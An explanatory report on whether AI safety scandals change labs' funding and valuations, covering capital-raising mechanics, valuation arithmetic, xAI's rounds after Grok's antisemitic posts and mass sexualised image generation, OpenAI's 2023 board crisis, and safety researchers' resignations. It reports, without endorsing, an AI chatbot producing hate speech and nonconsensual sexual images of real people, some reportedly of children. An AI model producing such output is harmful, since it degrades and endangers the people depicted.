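# Whether safety scandals affect AI labs' fundraising and valuations

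## How a safety scandal could change what a lab pays for capital

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They have promised to buy far more chips and data-centre space than their revenue covers, and they make up the difference with money from investors and lenders. Several labs have raised record sums during or soon after a public safety failure. The sums alone don't show whether investors care about such failures, because a lab that raised $10bn after a scandal might have raised more without it, or sold fewer shares for the same money.

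A safety scandal here means a publicised failure that casts doubt on how carefully a lab builds, tests or supervises its AI. Three types recur: harmful output, such as the antisemitic messages that xAI's chatbot Grok posted in July 2025; deaths that relatives or lawyers link to conversations with a chatbot; and resignations by safety staff who then criticise their employer in public. These could affect a lab's finances in different ways. A death can lead to a lawsuit and damages, while a resignation has no direct cost but makes an insider's warning public. Ordinary bad business news, such as slowing sales, is not a safety scandal, though it often comes in the same month.

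### How labs raise money

A private company usually raises money in a funding round, in which it sells new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. According to Fortune (2026), investment firms such as Altimeter and Sequoia led Anthropic's $65bn round in May 2026, and GIC, which invests Singapore's state reserves, was among the co-leaders. Big cloud companies had already promised $15bn of the total, including $5bn from Amazon.

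Even a huge funding round can depend on very few investors. OpenAI announced $110bn of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50bn from Amazon, and $30bn each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The round closed in March at $122bn, so those three supplied about 90% of it. Nvidia and SoftBank paid in instalments, and each had paid its last $10bn by early October, according to *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

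Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors, meaning they do business with the lab as well as owning its shares. OpenAI announced the investment alongside a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing. Unlike a pension fund, a supplier gets part of its investment back as sales, which gives it an extra reason to invest. That reason would still apply after a scandal if the lab's demand for chips didn't fall. SoftBank also has a reason to stay, because it holds about 13% of OpenAI, and at a valuation of $1.25tn a 10% fall would cut the value of that stake by about $16bn.

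Governments that invest through sovereign funds may also want more than a return. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, described a round led by Coatue, an American investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates, while OpenAI negotiated for more computing capacity from that country.

A tender offer is an organised purchase of existing shares, often from employees. It puts no cash into the company, but it sets a price for the shares. OpenAI's staff sold shares at a valuation of $500bn in October 2025 (Young, 2026, *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*).

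Labs also borrow. A lender receives interest instead of ownership and cares mainly about repayment. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, found that Anthropic had issued a convertible bond, a loan that the lender may swap for shares, and had a credit rating of BB+. That is one step below investment grade, the minimum that many cautious funds accept.

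An initial public offering (IPO) lets anyone buy a company's shares. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5bn from its November IPO, of which $91.6bn went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0bn of shares privately at the IPO price of $83 a share. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, raised $85.7bn in its own IPO in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

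OpenAI's finances illustrate why a lab needs outside capital. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, relayed reports that OpenAI had committed more than $665bn to chips and data centres, against annualised revenue of about $50bn. A lab in that position can accept a somewhat lower share price, but it would struggle if it couldn't raise its next round.

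### What a lower price costs

A company's valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the price of its latest shares. A post-money valuation includes the cash just raised, and a pre-money valuation excludes it.

Suppose a lab raises $20bn at a post-money valuation of $230bn. The new investors receive 8.7% of the company (20/230). If a scandal cuts the valuation by a tenth, to $207bn, the same $20bn buys 9.7% (20/207). The lab raises the same amount of cash, but the founders, staff and earlier investors bear the loss, as their combined share drops from 91.3% to 90.3%. If the company was really worth $230bn, the new investors paid $20bn for a stake worth $22.2bn.

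Dilution, the share of a company that existing owners give up when it sells new stock, is smaller when the round is small relative to the company's valuation. OpenAI first sought a pre-money valuation of $1.4tn in autumn 2026, then lowered it to $1.25tn. To raise its target of $30bn, it would have sold 2.1% of itself at the higher valuation and 2.3% at the lower one. The $150bn cut would therefore have reduced the existing owners' share by about an extra quarter of a percentage point.

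Mixing pre-money and post-money valuations can distort comparisons between rounds. OpenAI's $852bn valuation in March included the new money, while the $1.25tn valuation did not. Comparing the two is still correct for someone who bought in March, and gives the 47% rise that Young reports. If a company issues no other shares between rounds, its share price rises in proportion to the increase from the first round's post-money valuation to the next round's pre-money valuation. Comparing $1.25tn with February's pre-money $730bn would give 71%, which overstates the gain.

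### The valuation formula

In principle a company is worth the cash it will produce for its owners, with a deduction for the wait and the risk. The simplest version is

V = C / (r − g)

where V is the value, C is next year's cash flow, r is the cost of capital (the yearly return investors require before they will supply money) and g is the yearly growth of the cash flow. The formula is the sum of an endless series. Next year's cash is worth C/(1 + r) today, the cash of the year after is worth C(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on. As long as r is larger than g, the terms shrink and add up to C/(r − g).

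A lab with C = $30bn, r = 12% and g = 10% is worth 30/0.02, or $1,500bn. If investors come to require a return of 12.1%, its value falls to 30/0.021, or about $1,429bn. That rise of 0.1 percentage points lowers the value by about $71bn, or 4.8%.

The drop is large because the gap between r and g is narrow. If growth were 4% instead of 10%, the same change in r would lower the value by only 1.2%. A small change in the return investors require therefore most affects companies whose value comes mainly from growth far in the future.

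The numbers in the example are illustrative, and no company grows by 10% a year forever. Damodaran's $1.48tn valuation of Anthropic used a cost of capital of 9.74%, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). With that cost of capital and perpetual growth of 10%, the formula gives no finite value. Analysts avoid this problem by forecasting the fast-growing years one by one and applying the formula only to the slower years that follow.

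Other methods respond far less to r. Chan Ahn, in an estimate that appeared on the broker Webull's news feed, valued Anthropic at a fixed multiple of its 2036 cash flow. To justify a $2tn valuation, the company would need about $725bn of revenue that year if shareholders require a 10% return, and about $950bn if they require 13%. An increase of three percentage points in r therefore raises the required revenue by 31%. In a model of this type, raising r from 12% to 12.1% over ten years lowers the value by about 0.9%, or $13bn for a company worth $1,500bn. The perpetual formula gave $71bn for the same change, so any claim about what a scandal must have cost a lab through r depends heavily on the model used.

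In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance professor Ludovic Phalippou (2026) distrusts attempts to value the company because the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. He suspects that the difference between a valuation of $1tn and one of $1.5tn comes down to whether one assumes perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. That is too strong, since at Damodaran's cost of capital the extra half point adds only about 8% to the value of the later years. But his complaint about inputs is fair. Damodaran's own estimates of Anthropic's revenue in 2036 ran from $200bn in the worst case to $1.5tn in the best, and a 5% effect from a scandal would be very hard to detect in a range that wide.

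### Two channels, and refusal

A scandal could lower V through the cash-flow channel, by reducing the profits investors expect. Customers might leave, courts might award damages, or the lab might spend months on repairs while a rival releases its product. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, a report on Anthropic for the research firm Morningstar, Khan (2026) counts training in safety and alignment among the main sources of the company's competitive advantage. If that is right, a scandal at Anthropic would damage an advantage that investors are already paying for.

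This channel can act quickly when a lab relies on a few large customers. Damodaran notes that Anthropic's top five customers bring in 25% of its revenue, so losing an average one of them would cut revenue by about 5%. If the illustrative lab lost the same share of revenue and its cash flow fell in proportion, C would drop from $30bn to $28.5bn and V from $1,500bn to $1,425bn.

In the discount-rate channel, investors expect the same profits but require a higher return. The rise in the required return from 12% to 12.1% lowers the price by almost the same amount as the lost customer, and so does a decline in expected growth from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who sees only the price therefore cannot tell which of these has happened.

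A scandal can lower a lab's value without raising its cost of capital, the return investors require. Suppose it reveals a 1% chance that the lab will become worthless. Expected cash flow falls by 1%, and so does the lab's value. The cost of capital rises only if investors also want compensation for the uncertainty itself, perhaps because the disaster would strike when their other shares were falling too, or because they dislike owning such a company. The difference matters because a legal settlement lowers the lab's value once, whereas a higher cost of capital raises the return needed to justify every later data centre.

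A scandal could reduce the amount of capital a lab can raise without first making that capital more expensive, because some investors decline to invest rather than bargain over the price. A refusal changes only the list of shareholders if other investors are waiting to buy at the same price, but it could shrink the round badly if the round depends on a few very large investments. Amazon alone supplied 41% of OpenAI's $122bn round, and few investors anywhere could replace its $50bn.

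### The missing comparison

The cost of a scandal is the difference between the price a lab got and the price it would have got on the same date without the scandal. Nobody can observe the second price. Comparing the lab with its own past is a poor substitute, because much besides the scandal has also changed since then.

AI valuations have risen so fast that the effect of a scandal would be hard to see. *The AI boom is driving valuations sky-high almost overnight* (Garfinkle, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic, whose valuation rose from $61.5bn in March 2025 to $183bn later that year. If a scandal had reduced the later figure by 10%, the valuation would have been about $203bn without it. Investors would have lost about $20bn, even though the company's valuation had almost tripled.

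Observers can also mistake a fundraising shortfall for a penalty for poor safety, as OpenAI's autumn 2026 round shows. OpenAI had recently decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's own safety standards. Investors then resisted the $1.4tn valuation. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a report that the company had raised less than half of its $30bn target, and Deutscher wrote a few days later that $11bn had arrived and up to $9bn more might follow. But Tangermann attributed the shortfall to market sentiment and worries about debt, and American technology shares lost more than $1tn in value on 22 October alone.

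Comparing a lab with its rivals removes some of this noise. OpenAI lowered its asking price by 11%, while expectations for Anthropic's valuation fell by a quarter, from $2tn to $1.5tn. By those figures, OpenAI did not suffer more than its main competitor. But Anthropic had its own problems, including slower revenue growth. The comparison is also imperfect because a scandal at one lab may send customers to the other or frighten investors away from both.

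For companies with listed shares, researchers can compare share prices in the days around the news, a method called an event study. A private lab has no daily share price, and months can pass between funding rounds, during which new models, lawsuits and market swings can also affect its valuation.

### What would count as evidence

Since the ideal comparison is out of reach, the case for an effect has to rest on signs that investors or lenders treated a lab worse than they otherwise would have:

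- A lower price than rivals get. Investors often divide a valuation by yearly revenue. OpenAI's $1.25tn was about 25 times its annualised revenue, while Anthropic's price in May, $965bn on $47bn, was about 20 times. By this rough measure OpenAI carried no discount, though the figures come from different months and the two companies may not count revenue alike.
- A round that ends up smaller or later than planned. The target has to date from before the scandal, and the market should not have fallen in the meantime.
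- Investors dropping out. The departure of an existing shareholder would be more telling than a stranger's refusal, because existing shareholders usually know the company better and lose money themselves if its price falls.
- Harsher terms. Investors can ask for seats on the board, for the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company, or for instalments that depend on conditions. A lab can concede all of these and still announce the valuation it wanted.
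- A higher interest rate than other borrowers with the same credit rating pay, or a lender's demand for more security.

Any of these would be stronger evidence if the investor gave safety as the reason, or if the change came within days of the news. Private companies seldom publish the terms of their rounds, so harsher terms may not become public until someone leaks them or the lab files an IPO prospectus.

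## Grok's offensive output and xAI's funding rounds

xAI raised large sums within months of two safety scandals, both of which played out in full public view. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023 and released its chatbot, Grok, that November. Grok replies to users on X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, so anyone can see what it writes and draws. These are the main dates up to xAI's merger into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company:

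| Date | Scandal | Money |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | xAI raises $6bn at $18bn before the new money, $24bn after |
| December 2024 | | xAI raises another $6bn |
| March 2025 | | xAI buys X for $33bn in shares |
| July 2025 | Grok posts antisemitic messages | Pentagon announces a contract worth up to $200m |
| September 2025 | | Bloomberg reports a round of over $10bn at $200bn |
| 19 December 2025 | | Date of the contract for the Series E round |
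| Late December 2025 | Users start asking Grok to undress people in photos | |
| 6 January 2026 | Grok is producing thousands of sexualised images an hour | xAI announces that it has raised $20bn, at $230bn |
| January 2026 | Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia announce temporary bans | Tesla reveals that it put in $2bn |
| 2 February 2026 | | SpaceX takes over xAI at $250bn |

### Antisemitic posts, then a $200bn valuation

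In July 2025, xAI changed Grok to correct what Musk described as a "center-left bias". Grok then produced antisemitic propaganda and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Just Raised $20 Billion*. xAI later said it had removed the posts and banned Grok from generating hate speech on X.

About a week after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200m, the same ceiling as in its contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably picked its suppliers before the posts appeared, but it did not drop xAI afterwards. xAI's AI revenue reached about $1.35bn in 2025, 52% more than in 2024, according to *Elon Musk’s Hard Sell to Advertisers Failed to Move the Needle* (2026). Revenue may have dipped after July, but the yearly total rules out a collapse.

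xAI raised new money ten weeks after the posts. Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) named three of the investors: the American firm Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority and Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's Kingdom Holding. All three already owned shares. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024) listed Valor and Kingdom Holding among the buyers in May 2024, and xAI (2024) named the Qatari fund that December. After the posts, the three investors bought more at a valuation eight times that of May 2024, though some of the rise came from the purchase of X and from cash raised in between.

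The $200bn figure comes from a single unnamed Bloomberg source. It is consistent with xAI's later share count, since the 174.8m Series D shares outstanding in January 2026 would have cost about $11.5bn at that valuation. But the count doesn't show when the shares were sold, and they could have come from an earlier sale. If Bloomberg's source was wrong, the next known price is that of the Series E, which was higher. Either way, investors did not shun xAI after Grok's antisemitic posts, though this doesn't show whether they would have accepted a higher valuation, such as $220bn, without the posts.

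### Thousands of sexualised images an hour

xAI opened Grok's image generator and editor to all users in December 2025. By the end of the month, people were taking photos that others had posted on X and asking Grok to undress the people in them. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Gizmodo relayed her result: about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, against an average of 79 an hour for the five next-largest websites of this kind. At that rate Grok made about 160,000 in a day.

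Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that at least 23,000 of the images showed child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. She also cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X answered Gizmodo's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". xAI then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia's attorney general later argued that this restriction "simply made that generation profitable", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

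Governments reacted within days. French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors and media regulators, according to TechCentral.ie's *XAI raises $20bn despite Grok controversy* (2026), and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X.

### The $20bn round

On 6 January, the day Oh's count ended, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20bn, above its $15bn target. It named six financial investors: Valor, StepStone, Fidelity, Baron Capital, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund. Nvidia and the network-equipment maker Cisco were strategic investors. In the announcement, xAI promoted Grok's "lightning-fast" image generation and did not mention the scandal.

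Gizmodo asked xAI and its investors for comment. Baron declined, and the others did not immediately respond. Their silence could reflect either indifference or private worry.

Investors bought their shares under a contract dated 19 December 2025, according to SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026). They had therefore agreed to the deal, and probably to its price, before the images became news. A headline such as "xAI raises $20bn despite Grok controversy" is misleading about the decision to invest, although xAI did announce the round during the controversy. The contract came five months after the antisemitic posts, so it is better evidence of how investors saw those posts than of how they saw the images.

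### Looking for a penalty

xAI's $230bn valuation was high relative to its revenue. SpaceX's AI unit, which contains xAI and X, had revenue of $818m in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That is about $3.3bn a year, so investors paid roughly 70 times revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic later sought money at 20 to 25 times. Investors were clearly paying for expected growth, but the price could still have included a discount for Grok's offensive output.

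xAI's share count helps to pin down what the $230bn means. By 30 January the company had issued 254.2m Series E shares, and investors had committed to buy another 35.1m. If those shares account for the whole $20bn, each cost about $69. xAI had about 3.34bn shares in all, including staff options and awards, which at $69 each makes $231bn. The match suggests that the $230bn valuation includes the new cash, and that little of the $20bn was debt. xAI itself had not broken out debt and equity, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) noted. Before the new money, then, investors valued xAI at about $210bn.

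xAI raised a third more than its target, the opposite of what a penalty would produce. It is unclear when xAI enlarged the round. The merger agreement refers to the December contract "as amended", so some investors may have joined or added money after the images made the news. Those investors would be the best evidence that buyers knew about the images and invested anyway, but nobody has identified them.

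Eighteen days after the date of the contract, xAI announced that the round was complete. Bloomberg had described the investment as months in the making, which is normal for a deal of this size. On 30 January, buyers had yet to complete their purchases of 35.1m committed shares, worth about $2.4bn. They may have been hesitating, but they may also have joined the round late or planned to buy in instalments.

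xAI named 14 investors in its December 2024 round, but its January 2026 announcement named only five of them: Fidelity, MGX, Nvidia, Valor and the Qatar Investment Authority. Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, BlackRock and the chipmaker AMD were among those left out. Some of these firms may still have invested, since xAI wrote that other partners had also taken part, and others may have skipped the round because they already owned enough. None is known to have blamed Grok's behaviour.

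Investors had no seats on xAI's board at the end of January, when it had a single director, though worried investors might have asked for them. Any special protection attached to their shares was also short-lived, because the merger turned xAI shares into SpaceX shares a few weeks later.

### Who was buying

Musk had chosen investors who were unlikely to object. For the May 2024 round, xAI gave first refusal to people who had backed his other ventures, including X and SpaceX, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI*. One participant said xAI had excluded investors who had raised questions about problems at those ventures. If xAI kept selecting investors this way, we can infer little from the absence of public dropouts, because the investors most likely to leave were never let in. It would also mean xAI could raise money from friendly investors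 on terms that a lab without Musk could not get.

Several backers also did business with xAI. Nvidia, which had planned to invest up to $2bn, sells the chips that xAI spends its money on. MediaPost's *xAI Raises Billions In Additional Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Valor was interested in raising money to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. Tesla, where Musk is chief executive, puts Grok's voice assistant in its cars. Its $2bn investment came as a surprise to its shareholders, according to Fortune (2026). But these ties don't explain the whole round. Fidelity, Baron and StepStone are investment firms with no obvious supply contract to protect, and they presumably expected a return.

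Some investors may have seen loose safeguards as part of the product. Virginia's attorney general argues that xAI stripped out standard protections and marketed a "spicy mode" to push Grok to tens of millions of new users. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. Neither accusation has been proved. If either is right, the choice that caused the scandal also attracted users or attention, and the damage and the benefit would partly cancel out in the valuation. Investors could then have cared a good deal about both even if the valuation didn't change.

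### Growth compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

A rising market could have raised xAI's valuation regardless of Grok's output, and its rivals' valuations give a rough idea of how much. When xAI bought X in March 2025, Musk valued xAI at $80bn, or $113bn with X included. OpenAI raised money at a $300bn valuation the same month. For the later period, the table uses each company's next pre-money valuation, such as Anthropic's $350bn in February 2026.

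| Period | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to September or October 2025 | $113bn to $200bn (+77%) | $300bn to $500bn (+67%) | $61.5bn to $183bn (+198%) |
| Autumn 2025 to the next round | $200bn to $210bn (+5%) | $500bn to $730bn (+46%) | $183bn to $350bn (+91%) |

During the months of Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI's valuation grew slightly faster than OpenAI's and much more slowly than Anthropic's. xAI therefore appears to have been penalized only when it is compared with Anthropic, and with just two rivals there is no principled way to choose between the comparisons.

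xAI fell far behind in the autumn. If the $200bn in September excluded the new money, its share price did not rise at all. It would be tempting to blame the sexualised images, but investors signed the Series E contract before that scandal began. The antisemitic posts are a poor explanation as well, because the investors who paid $200bn in September already knew about them.

xAI's accounts offer a more ordinary explanation. The AI unit's operating loss grew from $1.6bn in 2024 to $6.4bn in 2025, according to pages of SpaceX's prospectus, and it spent $12.7bn on data centres and other equipment. Investors could reasonably have been less excited by that than by Anthropic's sales.

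Bad publicity may also have held the rivals back, or sent some of Grok's customers to them, so the gaps are only a rough guide. The dates also don't match exactly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later prices come from February 2026, about two months after xAI's contract, and prices in this market could rise a great deal in two months.

### The merger into SpaceX

xAI's next valuation came on 31 January 2026, while the images were still in the news, when SpaceX agreed to exchange 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share. Staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each share they fully owned, about 9% more than the roughly $69 that Series E investors had paid. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported valuations of $250bn for xAI and $1tn for SpaceX.

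Unlike the Series E price, the higher price SpaceX paid for xAI was set after the scandal. But Musk controlled both companies, and according to Financial Times sources cited by Harici, SpaceX based its price on the Series E valuation, so the price paid reflects what was known in December.

Since SpaceX paid mostly in shares, the 9% gain also depends on what those shares were worth. Investors had recently valued SpaceX at $800bn in a sale of existing shares. At that valuation, 0.1433 of a SpaceX share was worth about $60, and the Series E buyers had lost 13%. The merger needed approval from holders of a majority of the votes attached to xAI's preferred shares, the class that funding-round investors bought, so these buyers had some say. They may have approved because they wanted a stake in rockets and satellites. The deal worked out well for them, because an old xAI share was worth about $97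 at the $135 a share that SpaceX expected to charge in its June IPO, after a five-for-one split.

SpaceX could refuse to complete the merger if an event after 31 January seriously damaged xAI's business. The agreement therefore did not let SpaceX withdraw because of the images already in circulation, and the deal closed two days later. Since then xAI has had no share price of its own, and it has changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

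### Fines, lawsuits and lost business

Regulators have been slow. Ofcom said in October 2026 that it had reached the stage of deciding whether X met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). On 3 December, Vergnolle described the European Commission's investigation as still open. Neither regulator had fined X over the images by those dates. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated images.

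Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18m, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A 10% fine would be about $330m if based on the AI unit's revenue. It would be about $1.9bn if based on the revenue of the whole of SpaceX, which was $18.7bn in 2025. That is 0.7% of the $250bn price at which SpaceX bought xAI.

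The number of lawsuits over Grok's images is growing. On 11 November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that several people claim Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so a court would have to find a million violations for the penalties to reach 1% of $250bn. The company, now called SpaceXSI, calls such material abhorrent and says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

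By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530m for possible litigation losses, only part of which could relate to Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The figure was $354m in the company's first quarterly filing, summarised in August in MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The larger sum is 0.2% of xAI's merger price. These reserves cover only losses that the company considers probable and can estimate, so they exclude losses from a surprise verdict or an order to shut down a product.

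Lost business would be easiest to see in advertising. X's advertising revenue was $367m in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 20%, or roughly $90m, less than a year earlier, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business*. The images may well have contributed, but advertisers had been leaving since Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and Digital Applied (2026) noted that SpaceX blamed part of the first-quarter decline on a rebuild of its advertising system. Some advertisers had also returned to X to stay on good terms with Musk while he worked in the Trump administration, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

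User numbers are harder to interpret. xAI claimed about 600 million monthly users across X and Grok in January, and SpaceX's prospectus gave about 550 million for the end of March. People may have left because of the images, or the company may have counted more strictly in a document for which it is legally liable.

Meanwhile, SpaceX's AI unit found a source of revenue that doesn't depend on Grok's reputation. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with a lower rate for the first two months. The full rate comes to $15bn a year, more than four times the unit's annualized first-quarter revenue, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

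## Resignations by safety researchers and the money that followed

Grok's posts were public, but outsiders rarely see how a lab tests its models or why it overrules its own staff. Some of this can become public when a safety researcher resigns. Investors have had several chances to react to such resignations, and the first major case began with a dismissal at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to its mission, not to the investors. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, so many observers thought the dispute was about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown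 in trust and found that product safety was not the cause. The firing was therefore a governance crisis and only arguably a safety scandal.

OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer. Clark reported in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* that the investment firm Thrive would lead it at a valuation of at least $80bn. After Altman's dismissal, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the valuation was about $86bn and that the sale could have closed as early as December.

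Thrive had not sent the money, so it could still back out. It told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO*. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price.

OpenAI's investors spent the next few days trying to reverse the dismissal:

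- Over the weekend, Microsoft worked with Thrive and Tiger Global, another investment firm, to bring Altman back, as Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, reported. Microsoft's stake was worth more than $10bn.
- On Sunday night, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman, who had just resigned as OpenAI's president. It then signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*.
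- On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Some venture capital firms explored suing the board, though it was unclear what they would allege, according to Fortune (2023).
- Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the directors would go.

Most of the venture firms had bought their shares in April 2023 at a valuation of $29bn, so a sale at $86bn would have almost tripled the value of their stakes on paper. According to Beltran (2023), they fought Altman's removal because OpenAI might become worthless if he moved to Microsoft. They had few formal powers, since their shares gave them a cut of the profits but no control. Their main leverage was the money they had not yet paid, and they used it against the directors who had removed Altman, before those directors had explained their reasons in any detail.

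Thrive completed the purchase in February 2024, about two months late because of the crisis, at the original $86bn valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The crisis may still have lowered OpenAI's value, because Thrive had negotiated the price before the dismissal and OpenAI had kept growing since. Bloomberg had reported in December 2023 that OpenAI was discussing a new round at $100bn or more. If that figure was realistic, the employees sold at a discount of at least 14%. But buyers often pay less in a tender offer than in a funding round, and the talks suggest that other investors were ready to pay more within weeks of Altman's return.

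### Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 without criticising it in public, and wrote that he was confident it would build safe AI. Jan Leike, who had led the research on controlling very capable AI with him, left the same week. On 17 May, Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing capacity the year before. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

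OpenAI closed its next funding round on 2 October 2024, raising $6.6bn at a post-money valuation of $157bn. The valuation before the new cash was about $150bn, so the share price had risen by roughly 75% since February. Thrive led again, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank also invested.

The investors could demand their money back if OpenAI failed to become a more conventional for-profit company within two years, but they did not ask for protection against careless safety work. The change in structure would weaken the nonprofit's control of the business and remove the limits on investors' profits. After the events of November 2023, investors had an obvious reason to want both. If the crisis made OpenAI's capital more expensive, it probably did so through this condition. The investors may have seen the nonprofit board, which was meant to put safety ahead of profit, as a risk to their money.

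### The departures of 2026

The table pairs each of five public warnings by departing staff with the next financing event at their lab. The earlier valuation includes any cash just raised, while the later one excludes the cash raised in the new round, except at the IPO.

| Who left, and when the warning appeared | Next financing event | Earlier valuation | Next valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 17 May 2024 | $6.6bn round, 2 October 2024 | $86bn | $150bn |
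| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 9 February 2026 | $30bn round, 12 February 2026 | $183bn | $350bn |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, 11 February 2026 | $110bn of investment, 27 February 2026 | $500bn | $730bn |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 8 September 2026 | IPO, 19 November 2026 | $965bn | about $1.5tn |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 3 October 2026 | Round seeking $30bn, autumn 2026 | $852bn | $1.25tn |

Sharma led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic. His resignation letter warned that the world was in peril, from AI and from other crises, and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. It announced its $30bn round three days later. The press had reported the $350bn valuation in early January, so the investors had settled on it about a month before Sharma left. They didn't renegotiate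 it after his letter, but they had hardly any time to do so.

Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people tell the chatbot about their fears and illnesses, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit that information. OpenAI pointed to its published policy of keeping conversations private from advertisers. OpenAI's deal with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank followed about two weeks later, again after long negotiations.

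#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation is a better test because it came ten weeks before Anthropic's IPO and reached a large audience. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the labs' safety work is real but inadequate, and that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

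Anthropic responded by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, though he called the risk from current models low.

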